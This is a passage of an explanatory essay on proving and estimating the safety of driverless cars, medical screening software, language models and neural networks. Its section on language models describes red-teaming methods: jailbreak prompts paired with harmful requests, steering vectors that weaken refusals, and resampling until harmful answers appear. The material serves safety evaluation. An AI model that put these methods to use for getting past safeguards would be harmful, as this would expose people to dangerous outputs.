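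Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with the miles driven, but it normally needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify one from simulations, and two reasonable-looking priors can give very different answers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less prior information. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

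The assessors make one limited statement, called a partial prior. For example, they might be 90% confident that the car's rate of fatal crashes is at most a tenth of the human rate. They don't specify how the 90% is spread below that rate, or how the other 10% is spread above it. The method then considers every complete prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

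When the car has had no fatal crashes, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities:

- With probability θ, the rate is exactly at the assessors' target, ε₀. This is the worst rate that fits their belief, so it makes a clean record as unlikely as the belief allows.
- With probability 1 − θ, the rate is just above ε, the limit they want to claim. A much worse car would probably have crashed already, while one just over the limit is the hardest to expose.

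After t miles without a fatal crash, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = θe^(−ε₀t) / (θe^(−ε₀t) + (1 − θ)e^(−εt)).

To reach 95%, the assessors therefore need

t = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (ε − ε₀).

With Kalra and Paddock's rate as ε and a tenth of it as ε₀, the distances are:

| Prior confidence (θ) that the rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Miles without a fatal crash for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
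| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior confidence of 90% reduces the required 275 million miles by almost three-quarters. With prior confidence below about 56%, the method requires more miles than the RAND calculation. The two totals aren't directly comparable, though, because only the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this particular car is within the limit.

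### When the record includes deaths

If the assessors allow that the car might never have a fatal crash, the least favourable prior puts all their favourable belief on that possibility. A single fatal crash then rules it out, and their confidence falls to zero. They avoid this by also stating a lower limit on the rate of fatal crashes, which is reasonable because other people will sometimes run into the car.

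Take the local human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles as the limit. Suppose the assessors believe that Waymo's rate is at most half of that, and they are certain that it is at least 0.2. After 271.3 million miles, their confidence that Waymo is no worse than human drivers would be:

| Fatal crashes | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 65% | 94% |
| 3 | 15% | 61% |

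Two fatal crashes barely change the confidence of assessors who began at 90%, but a third cuts it to 61%, even though three in 271.3 million miles is only half the human rate. This happens because the least favourable prior allows only two possibilities, an extremely safe car or one slightly worse than human drivers, and an extremely safe car would very rarely have three fatal crashes. If the assessors could justify placing their initial 90% confidence on a rate of exactly half the human one, the same three crashes would raise it to 96%.

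The result is therefore extremely sensitive to the quality of the records. One missing police report could change the count from three fatal crashes to two, and the result from 61% to 94%. IIHS had to reduce 1,692 crash reports to 977 separate incidents before it could begin, and its president, David Harkey, said in the IIHS release that the current system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Better crash records might add more certainty than many millions of additional miles.

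The miles already driven may also be poor evidence about future driving. Suppose the assessors are 94% confident about the old cities and think there is a 10% chance that a new city differs in a way that matters. They can then safely claim at most 84% confidence for the new city. The same subtraction works for a software update that might have made the car worse.

### Letting early miles justify later ones

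A company can start with a few driverless cars and add more while nothing goes wrong, rather than having to prove the cars' death rate before the first trip. In a 2021 paper on "bootstrapping" confidence from past safe operation, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how much confidence this justifies. They focus on the chance of an accident in the next stage, which is much easier to limit than the long-run rate.

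Suppose the assessors are 90% confident that a car will never cause a fatal crash, but know nothing about how dangerous it is otherwise. The car then completes a first stage of driving without causing one. The worst case for a second stage of the same length is that the car is moderately dangerous. A very dangerous car would probably have caused a fatal crash in the first stage, and a nearly perfect one would probably get through the second without causing any. The worst-case car causes an average of 0.72 fatal crashes per stage. Given the assessors' 90% confidence that the car will never cause one, this makes the chance of a fatal crash in the second stage 2.6%.

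That limit is the same for any distance, provided the next stage is as long as all the driving so far. After 10 million clean miles, the chance of causing a fatal crash in the next 10 million is at most 2.6%. Average human drivers have about a 20% chance of being involved in a fatal crash over that distance, and perhaps a 10% chance of causing one. Early trips can therefore be a reasonable risk long before anyone can be confident about the death rate. Littlewood and Strigini's argument about software implies that, without any prior belief, the chance of completing the next stage without causing a fatal crash would be only one half.

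The limit rises with the length of the stage, from 0.4% for a stage a tenth as long as the record so far to 7% for one ten times as long. Waymo's early growth was steeper than in either case. According to the mileage figures in Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo drove 70,000 miles without a driver in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. Its San Francisco record could justify little of that growth, so the company had to rely on its miles in Phoenix and on its other evidence.

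Short stages give the company more chances to stop and limit how many cars are on the road if the belief turns out to be wrong, but they don't reduce the total risk of driving a given distance. One fatal crash that the car causes would refute the belief that it never causes any, and the assessors would have to begin again with a weaker belief.

### Whether the prior decides the answer

Critics can object that the results of these calculations depend mostly on the prior, and the tables support this objection. An assessor with a prior of 95% needs no test miles. Raising the prior from 80% to 90% cuts the required driving by 83 million miles, and no experiment can show that 90% was the right number. A company that wants to launch early has a reason to choose the higher prior.

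Defenders can answer that any decision to put a car on the road relies on such a judgement. Even with Kalra and Paddock's test, someone has to approve the first mile without test results. The conservative method makes the judgement explicit and shows how much the conclusion depends on it. A regulator could require a statement of the judgement before the miles begin, then calculate how low the prior confidence could be before the conclusion changed. For the car with 76 million clean miles, the minimum is 90%. If outside experts would accept a prior confidence of no more than 80%, their confidence after those miles would be about 89%.

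This reply shows that the method makes its assumptions explicit, but not that they are true. To show that, assessors need a record of how often their past judgements were right. Waymo has the beginnings of one. It approves each release through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough to use, and treats the crash data as a check on that process. The low injury rates suggest that its approvals have been sound on average, although the same process approved cars that drove past school buses and into construction sites.

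There is hardly any such record for deaths. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that Waymo's death rate is below the human one. After 271.3 million miles, that confidence would rise only to 94% if there were two fatal crashes, and would fall to 61% if there were three. A claim today that the rate is lower therefore rests mainly on the prior. The case for driving the next few million miles is much stronger, because it only has to limit the risk of that one stage, and most serious faults will show up in the injury figures within weeks.

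## How much harm one failure does: medical screening and catastrophic misuse

A robotaxi company can study a crash, repair the software and keep operating. When a single failure could be catastrophic, developers can't wait until after a failure to fix the system, so it has to work every time people use it. Showing that it will takes far more tests than showing that failures are rare.

### Comparing tests with uses

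Suppose developers release a system only if it passes n independent tests, and people then use it m times on similar inputs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes every test and later fails at least once is

(1 − p)^n × (1 − (1 − p)^m).

As in the calculation for a driverless car's next stage of driving, the worst case is a moderately unreliable system. Calculus puts it where (1 − p)^m = n/(n + m), and the chance there is

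(n/(n + m))^(n/m) × m/(n + m).

This worst-case chance depends only on the ratio of uses to tests:

| Uses compared with tests | Largest chance of passing and then failing in use |
|---|---|
| A hundredth as many | 0.4% |
| A tenth as many | 3.5% |
| The same number | 25% |
| 10 times as many | 72% |
| 100 times as many | 95% |

If the number of tests equals the number of uses, the worst-case system has a 50% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 50% chance of failing in use, so the chance of both is 25%. To keep that combined chance below 5%, developers need about seven tests for every use, and to keep it below 1%, they need about 36. Like δ, these percentages describe the whole procedure, not a particular system that has passed.

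If people can tolerate some failures, the number of uses doesn't matter. Doubling the uses doubles both the harm and the benefit, so a regulator can compare the two for a single use. A test that supports a failure rate of at most one in a thousand is equally good evidence for a hundred uses and for a million.

### Choosing a threshold for medical screening

Screening programmes already tolerate failures, because doctors miss some disease. Suppose software gives each scan a score, clears patients who score below a threshold and sends the rest to a doctor. A low threshold misses few diseased patients but leaves doctors with most of the work. *Learn then Test* (2021), by Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues, gives a general method for choosing such a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For screening, it works like this:

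1. Fix the highest acceptable miss rate (ε) and the chance of a wrong bound (δ), and list some candidate thresholds.
2. Run the finished software on calibration patients, who have a confirmed disease and played no part in training.
3. For each threshold, count the misses and calculate how likely so few would be if the true miss rate were ε.
4. Accept the threshold only if that probability is at most δ.
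5. From the accepted thresholds, choose the one that sends the fewest patients to doctors.

Suppose the miss rate must be at most 2%, with 95% confidence, and a threshold is tested on 2,000 calibration patients. A threshold with a true miss rate of 2% would miss 40 of them on average. It would have a 4.2% chance of missing 29 or fewer and a 6.0% chance of missing 30 or fewer. Since 95% confidence allows at most a 5% chance of accepting such a threshold, an acceptable threshold may miss at most 29 patients, or 1.45%.

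The limit of 29 misses is right for one threshold chosen in advance. If the developers try 20 thresholds and give each a twentieth of δ, each may have only 23 misses. They can avoid this stricter limit by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from the most cautious to the least, and stopping at the first one that fails. A bad threshold can then pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes. The chance of that is at most δ, so each threshold may again have 29 misses.

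By the zero-failure rule, a test on only 149 diseased patients could support the same 2% limit if the software misses none of them. But a good threshold with a true miss rate of 1% would pass that test only 22% of the time, compared with about 98% for the test on 2,000 patients. The larger sample is expensive to collect. If one person in 150 has the disease, the developers must screen about 300,000 people to find 2,000 patients, then follow them long enough to confirm who was ill.

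Some misses are also worse than others. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial that covers the method, defines "risk" as the average of a loss, a number that is high when a prediction does badly. Developers could count a missed slow-growing tumour as 1 and a missed aggressive one as 10. Extreme losses, however, require far more data. Suppose the worst error counts as 1,000 and the average loss must stay below 0.02. Even if no calibration patient suffers any loss, the developers need about 150,000 patients, compared with 149 if the worst error counted as 1, because one such error per 50,000 patients would alone bring the average loss to 0.02.

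### Sending uncertain cases to a doctor

The software in this example only clears people, and a doctor examines everyone else. Suppose doctors who read every scan miss 10% of diseased patients. If the software wrongly clears 2% of diseased patients and doctors miss 10% of the others, together they miss 11.8%. The software therefore adds at most two percentage points to the miss rate, and less if doctors would have missed some of the patients it wrongly clears.

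This calculation assumes that doctors read the remaining scans as well as before. They might do better with fewer scans, or worse if they start to rely on the software's score. The guarantee covers only the software, so a hospital has to measure how well the doctors and software perform together.

Sweden's MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, tested software for breast cancer screening. The software scored mammograms from about 53,000 women for cancer risk on a scale of 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan, or two if the score was 10. In a comparison group of similar size, two radiologists read every scan, which is common practice in Europe. Using the software reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 338 cancers in the software group, against 262 in the comparison group.

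*The Lancet* published the results on missed cancers in January 2026. In the software group, 82 women (1.55 per 1,000) received a cancer diagnosis between screenings, against 93 (1.76 per 1,000) in the comparison group. These include cancers that the screening missed and others that grew afterwards. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with two readers. The 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the software narrowly passed.

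That is a statistical guarantee, and formal proof probably couldn't replace it, because a cancer on a mammogram is as hard to specify in logic as a cracked weld. At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, so the trial doesn't justify letting software clear women on its own.

### Subgroups and individual patients

As with rare weld defects, an average guarantee can hide a group of patients that the software serves badly. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 calibration patients have a rare type of tumour, and the software misses 10 of them and 19 of the other 1,900. The total of 29 misses is low enough for the threshold to pass, but patients with the rare tumour face a 10% chance of a miss.

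Developers can test each group separately if they know which groups matter and have enough patients in each. With 100 patients in a group, they can't establish a 2% limit on the miss rate, because even zero misses would only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 3.0%. To establish the 2% limit for ten groups at once, with 95% confidence overall, they need at least 263 patients in every group and no misses.

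Patients would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like themselves. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains why they can't have one without further assumptions. It considers methods that predict a range for a quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure next year. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, had proved that if such a method guarantees a set probability that the range contains the true value, for every individual and any data distribution, its ranges must be infinitely wide on average. The theorem applies when measurements vary continuously, so that no two patients are exactly alike.

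Nobody in the sample is identical to the next patient, and people very similar to that patient might respond differently from everyone else. A method that must be right whatever the truth is has to account for this possibility, and it can do so only by treating every outcome as possible.

A weaker guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least 5% of patients. Developers can get this by making the overall miss rate very low. If it is at most 0.1%, no such group can have a miss rate above 2%, even if all the misses fall in that group. But showing a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 diseased patients with no misses. The 2019 paper proves that no method can do much better for every possible group at once. According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), other researchers have proved similar limits for estimates of an individual's average or median outcome.

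These theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every distribution. If doctors know that risk changes smoothly with age, they can learn about a 60-year-old from people aged 59 and 61. The guarantee then depends on that assumption as well as on the sample.

### Certificates for dangerous answers

A language model that misses a typing error does little harm, but one that explains how to make a biological weapon might contribute to a disaster. Researchers have begun to certify limits on how often models give such dangerous answers. They draw random prompts, have another model judge the answers, and calculate the limits with the Clopper-Pearson method.

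Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, bounded how often whole conversations with a language model turn catastrophic. They linked related questions in a network and drew random sequences from it. A hundred questions allow 10 billion sequences of five, far more than any fixed benchmark contains. They think a catastrophic conversation can be found for any model, so they compare models by how often a random conversation is catastrophic. For the worst of the leading models they tested, the certified lower limit on that rate was as high as 70%.

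A lower limit of 70% is strong evidence of danger. Evidence of safety is harder to get this way, because an upper limit covers only conversations drawn by the same procedure, and real attackers use other methods. Averages also hide differences between prompts, as they do between patients. *Lumos* (2025) reports separate certificates for ten harmful prompts, each combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks. One 4-billion-parameter model was safe at least 75% of the time on six prompts, but at most 21% of the time on three others.

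Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the chance that one fixed prompt produces a harmful answer. None of the answers sampled at a low randomness setting was harmful, so the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on that chance was zero. At a higher setting, four of the sampled answers were harmful.

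Nazeri and colleagues' method gives a lower limit on the probability of harm, without sampling error. The model assigns a probability to each next word, so multiplying these gives the exact probability of a whole answer. The method searches for harmful answers, guided by patterns in the model's internal activity, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this sum, even if the search was poor. The limit has no δ, and it is wrong only if the judge mislabels an answer. It amounts to a proof that the model is dangerous to some degree. Proving safety in the same way would mean listing nearly all the harmless answers, and there are far too many.

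### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Sampling usually misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI point out that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear among a million simulated ones; the chance is about 10%. They suggest importance sampling, which means drawing more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias.

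Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million tries, and an altered copy gives it once in ten. Researchers can sample from the copy and count each appearance of that answer as a hundred-thousandth of a failure. The average is then one in a million, which matches the original model's rate, but estimating it takes a few dozen samples instead of several million.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the altered copy by adding to the model's internal activity a vector that weakens its tendency to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with one-twentieth to one-tenth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

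They also showed how misleading it can be to test only one answer per prompt. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models, without trying to bypass the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced something harmful at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

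The estimates depended heavily on wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When another model reworded the request in 25 ordinary ways, the estimate for the worst version was 1.5 in a thousand, 300 million times as high. A certificate for one prompt is therefore very weak evidence about the risk when a user asks the same thing differently.

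Importance sampling can also give an estimate that is far too low, because it leaves out any kind of harmful answer that the original model can give but the altered copy never produces. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a model available only through a website.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on much simpler cases. They used models with one to four layers and asked how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token. They used 4.3 billion runs per case to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each method 65,536 runs to estimate them. Importance sampling generally did best.

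Wu and Hilton were still interested in a method that needs no example of the failure, because a search for one may fail. The method splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 real runs yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that in practice the method tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities, while importance sampling often underestimated them by returning zero.

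Parulekar and Liu propose a third approach, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a model has to pass eight stages before it fails, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage gets through it, the failure rate is one in 100 million. Researchers can measure each stage with a modest number of runs by restarting from those that got furthest. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method that overestimates could do better. A safety assessor would rather overestimate the risk of a catastrophic failure than underestimate it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to the text itself in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They repeatedly shift their samples towards half-written answers that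 look likely to turn harmful, and report better estimates for both small and large models.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The methods above estimate a small probability for inputs that are already specified. Developers who have tested a thousand prompts also want to know how likely the worst of a million user prompts is to produce a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere measure each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, take the ten highest, and extrapolate from them with a formula from extreme value theory.

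Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing harm, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 then has a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%, both far higher than the chance for any test prompt.

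Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were much further off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer would have taken too much computation.

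Developers can use such forecasts to anticipate a problem that their tests haven't yet produced. The forecasts aren't guarantees, because no δ limits the chance that one is too low. Jones and colleagues also tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in prompts, and they assumed that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but small errors grow over that range. In the example above, the forecast for the worst prompt in a billion is 45% if the exponent shrinks by a third at each further step, but 9% if it shrinks by a fifth.

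### A billion uses

Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day, so a billion uses takes less than a day. Suppose developers release a model after 3 million tests without a dangerous answer, which supports a limit of one dangerous answer per million uses at 95% confidence. The chance that a model passes this test and then gives at least one dangerous answer in its first billion uses can be as high as 98%. That chance is highest for a model that gives about six dangerous answers per billion uses, which is rare enough that it would almost always pass the test.

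The developers would need about 36 billion tests without a failure to bring the 98% down to 1%. They would need about 13 trillion to cover a year at a billion uses a day.

Judging the answers may be a bigger obstacle to 36 billion tests than computing power. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes safety tests with a million samples for each of 50 prompts, which took roughly two weeks on eight graphics processors. At that speed, 8,000 processors could handle 36 billion samples in about ten days, though long answers would take more time. But if an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, people will have to check 36,000 false alarms. If it misses half of the dangerous answers, the tests provide only half as much evidence. The model also has to be good enough to pass, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that small current models are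 far from that.

Developers can reduce the number of tests by adding a second check, as hospitals do. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10 million uses, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in a thousand. If the two fail independently, a dangerous answer gets through once in 10 billion uses, and the chance of at least one in a billion uses is about 10%. About 30 million ordinary tests and 3,000 dangerous examples would be enough to support the two rates at 95% confidence each. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) shows how to certify such a filter. The method tests several versions of the filter's instructions on malicious examples, divides δ among the versions, and measures how useful each one is on separate harmless examples.

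But the independence assumption is as doubtful here as it was for backup versions of aircraft software. A wording that causes the model to fail may cause the filter to fail for the same reason, especially if both were trained on similar text.

A single dangerous answer leads to catastrophe only if somebody wants to use it, understands it and obtains the materials. The need for these steps may prevent nearly all possible disasters, but estimates of how likely people are to complete them come from expert judgement, and no test of the model can measure those probabilities.

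### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation like this can easily produce a risk of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. It gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

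P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the estimated risk of catastrophe in a report is one in a billion. Readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

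A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe a safety study for a particle accelerator on Long Island, which put the risk of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the study had assumed, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still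 very low.

Reducing δ adds little to a statistical guarantee once a biased sample, a faulty judge or a bug in the code that counts failures is a more likely source of error than bad luck in sampling. Hardware faults limit the value of repeating a primality test in the same way.

Formal proofs have the same weakness. Ord and colleagues consider reports in which a catastrophe is judged impossible. P(X given A) is then zero, but the risk from a flawed argument remains. With the numbers used above, a proof leaves a risk of 1 in a million, and a statistical limit of one in a billion leaves 1.001 in a million. If the two arguments are equally likely to be flawed, and a flaw is equally dangerous in both, the proof lowers the risk by about 0.1%. A proof is much safer only if its assumptions are more reliable or their failure is less dangerous.

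A flawed argument could also have overstated the risk, but Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. A more serious difficulty, which they admit, is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument failed. They therefore work backwards from the risk people would accept. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With a world population of 6.5 billion and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They see no good reason to be confident that it was.

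This reasoning could block almost any new technology if the possibility of a flaw were always decisive. Ord and colleagues suggest adding arguments that would fail for different reasons. The collider's safety analysis included two such arguments about black holes. The first was that they would evaporate at once. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would probably be harmless, because dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

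For a language model, developers could combine a test of its answers with a proof that the release software never outputs an answer that a filter has blocked. The two can fail independently, since a biased sample of prompts would not affect the proof and a bug in the release software would not affect the test. But if the developers have overlooked a whole class of dangerous knowledge, both will fail, because neither the judge that grades the test answers nor the filter will recognise it.

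## What a proof covers and what it costs

Developers can choose proof over testing only if somebody can produce the proof. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can produce one for AI that acts in the physical world, and that better AI is unlikely to change that soon enough to help. He was responding to proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues.

### Dickson's objections

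Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to symbols, while safety depends on physical events. He gives the example of Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the software fail. The result didn't cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

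To prove more, engineers need a model of the world, and Dickson thinks the models are hopelessly incomplete for the most serious threats. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

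Even a perfect model needs data on the system's initial state. In 2024, Google researchers finished a map of about one-millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes and describe only one person.

Dickson also doubts that buyers could make use of a proof. They can check every step of it and still not know whether it describes the machine in front of them. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

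A proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson expects that examples would exist if such proofs were practical. He knows of no comparable proof for any engineered system. The proofs for the helicopter in DARPA's HACMS programme covered parts of its software and not its flight, so they are not a counterexample.

### Designing systems that can be proved safe

Omohundro replied that engineers can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove, instead of analysing whatever already exists. For a DNA synthesis machine, he suggested a rule that it make only sequences with a valid digital signature from a safety authority. The hardware would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers could then try to prove that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, without having to model human cells.

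This answers Dickson's objection about simulating the body but leaves the biological judgement to the people who sign. If they approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid.

Omohundro also points out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. For example, the energy E of a weight on a frictionless spring never changes. A spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance x stores ½kx², so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, that limit is 10 centimetres, however long the weight swings. This proof works because someone found a simple quantity that limits the motion, but nobody has found one for an epidemic.

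Omohundro's other example was bridges. Engineers have detailed rules for building them, and a program could check a proof that a new design follows every rule. One critic objected that those rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries, which is why he wants stricter rules.

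The choice of model can also make a proof trivial. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A circuit diagram leaves out generator failure, so using it to prove that the ship keeps its power would be easy and useless. A model of every atom in the generator would be impossible to use. Omohundro replied that engineers can't prevent physical failures, but they can limit the likelihood of failures and the damage they do. Those probabilities have to come from tests and operating records, so his proof would rest partly on a statistical guarantee.

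Omohundro's approach works best when a rule about a device's own behaviour is enough to prevent the harm, and helps much less when safety depends on what other people or their software do next. For example, engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that its harmless-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because they would first have to describe that bug. Omohundro's reply also gives no example of a deployed physical system with the kind of proof that Dickson asked for.

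### What can be proved about neural networks

Researchers can prove properties of a neural network on its own. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers built 45 small networks to do its job, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and recommends a turn. One property they check is that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

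*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) checked properties of neural networks for every input in a given range. It also proved that this kind of checking is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive one unchanged. So no method can be fast on every such network unless P equals NP. Each neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

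Modern verifiers avoid trying most of these combinations. Suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A verifier has to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums shows only that the total is at most 2. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. When x is positive, the second neuron is off, and when x is negative, the first is off. The total is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. On a large network, a verifier may need millions of splits or run out of time.

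Verifiers compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The original checks had taken between seconds and days, and some never finished. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found an input that violates it. (Counting every violation, as the exact method compared with RoMA does, is much harder than finding one.)

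Results for some of the other networks show what verifiers can now handle:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable, according to a learned model of its motion | 68 proved, 12 refuted, out of 80 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same when the camera moves or turns by a tiny amount | 93 proved, 6 refuted, out of 100 |
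| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same after small changes to the pixels | 127 proved, 33 refuted, out of 200 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. That share depends on which problems the entrants proposed, so it doesn't predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new network.

Many of the proved properties are extremely narrow. For indoor object recognition, a typical proof covers a camera movement of only a hundredth of a millimetre. The drone result is broader, but it relies on a second small network to model the drone's physics. Dickson's objection about models applies in full here, because if that network misrepresents a gust of wind, the real drone may be unstable even though the proof is correct.

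The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Two other image classifiers were transformers, the basic design behind language models. They had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Some of the image-generating networks, which had between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, also used transformers, but the questions about them let only five input numbers vary. Another set of problems concerned sentences, including questions about whether a chatbot is human, but nobody in the competition proved anything about a chatbot's answers. The verified part was a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which received each sentence as a list of 30 numbers from a much larger, unverified model.

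Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such image classifier that is right on 83.5% of ordinary test images. For only 66.0% of images could a verifier prove that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A wider version was right on 85.4% of images, but the proved share fell to 60.3%, and the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14% of images, up from 7%.

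### How verified systems fail

A proof can cover the wrong property. Researchers had proved that the handshake in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi traffic, kept the encryption key secret and confirmed the identity of both devices. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) still broke it by tricking devices into installing the same key twice. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat and let an attacker decrypt messages. The attack didn't contradict either proved property, because the proof had left out the moment when a device installs the key.

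Unverified code around a verified part is another source of failures. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. None was in the protocols the developers had proved correct.

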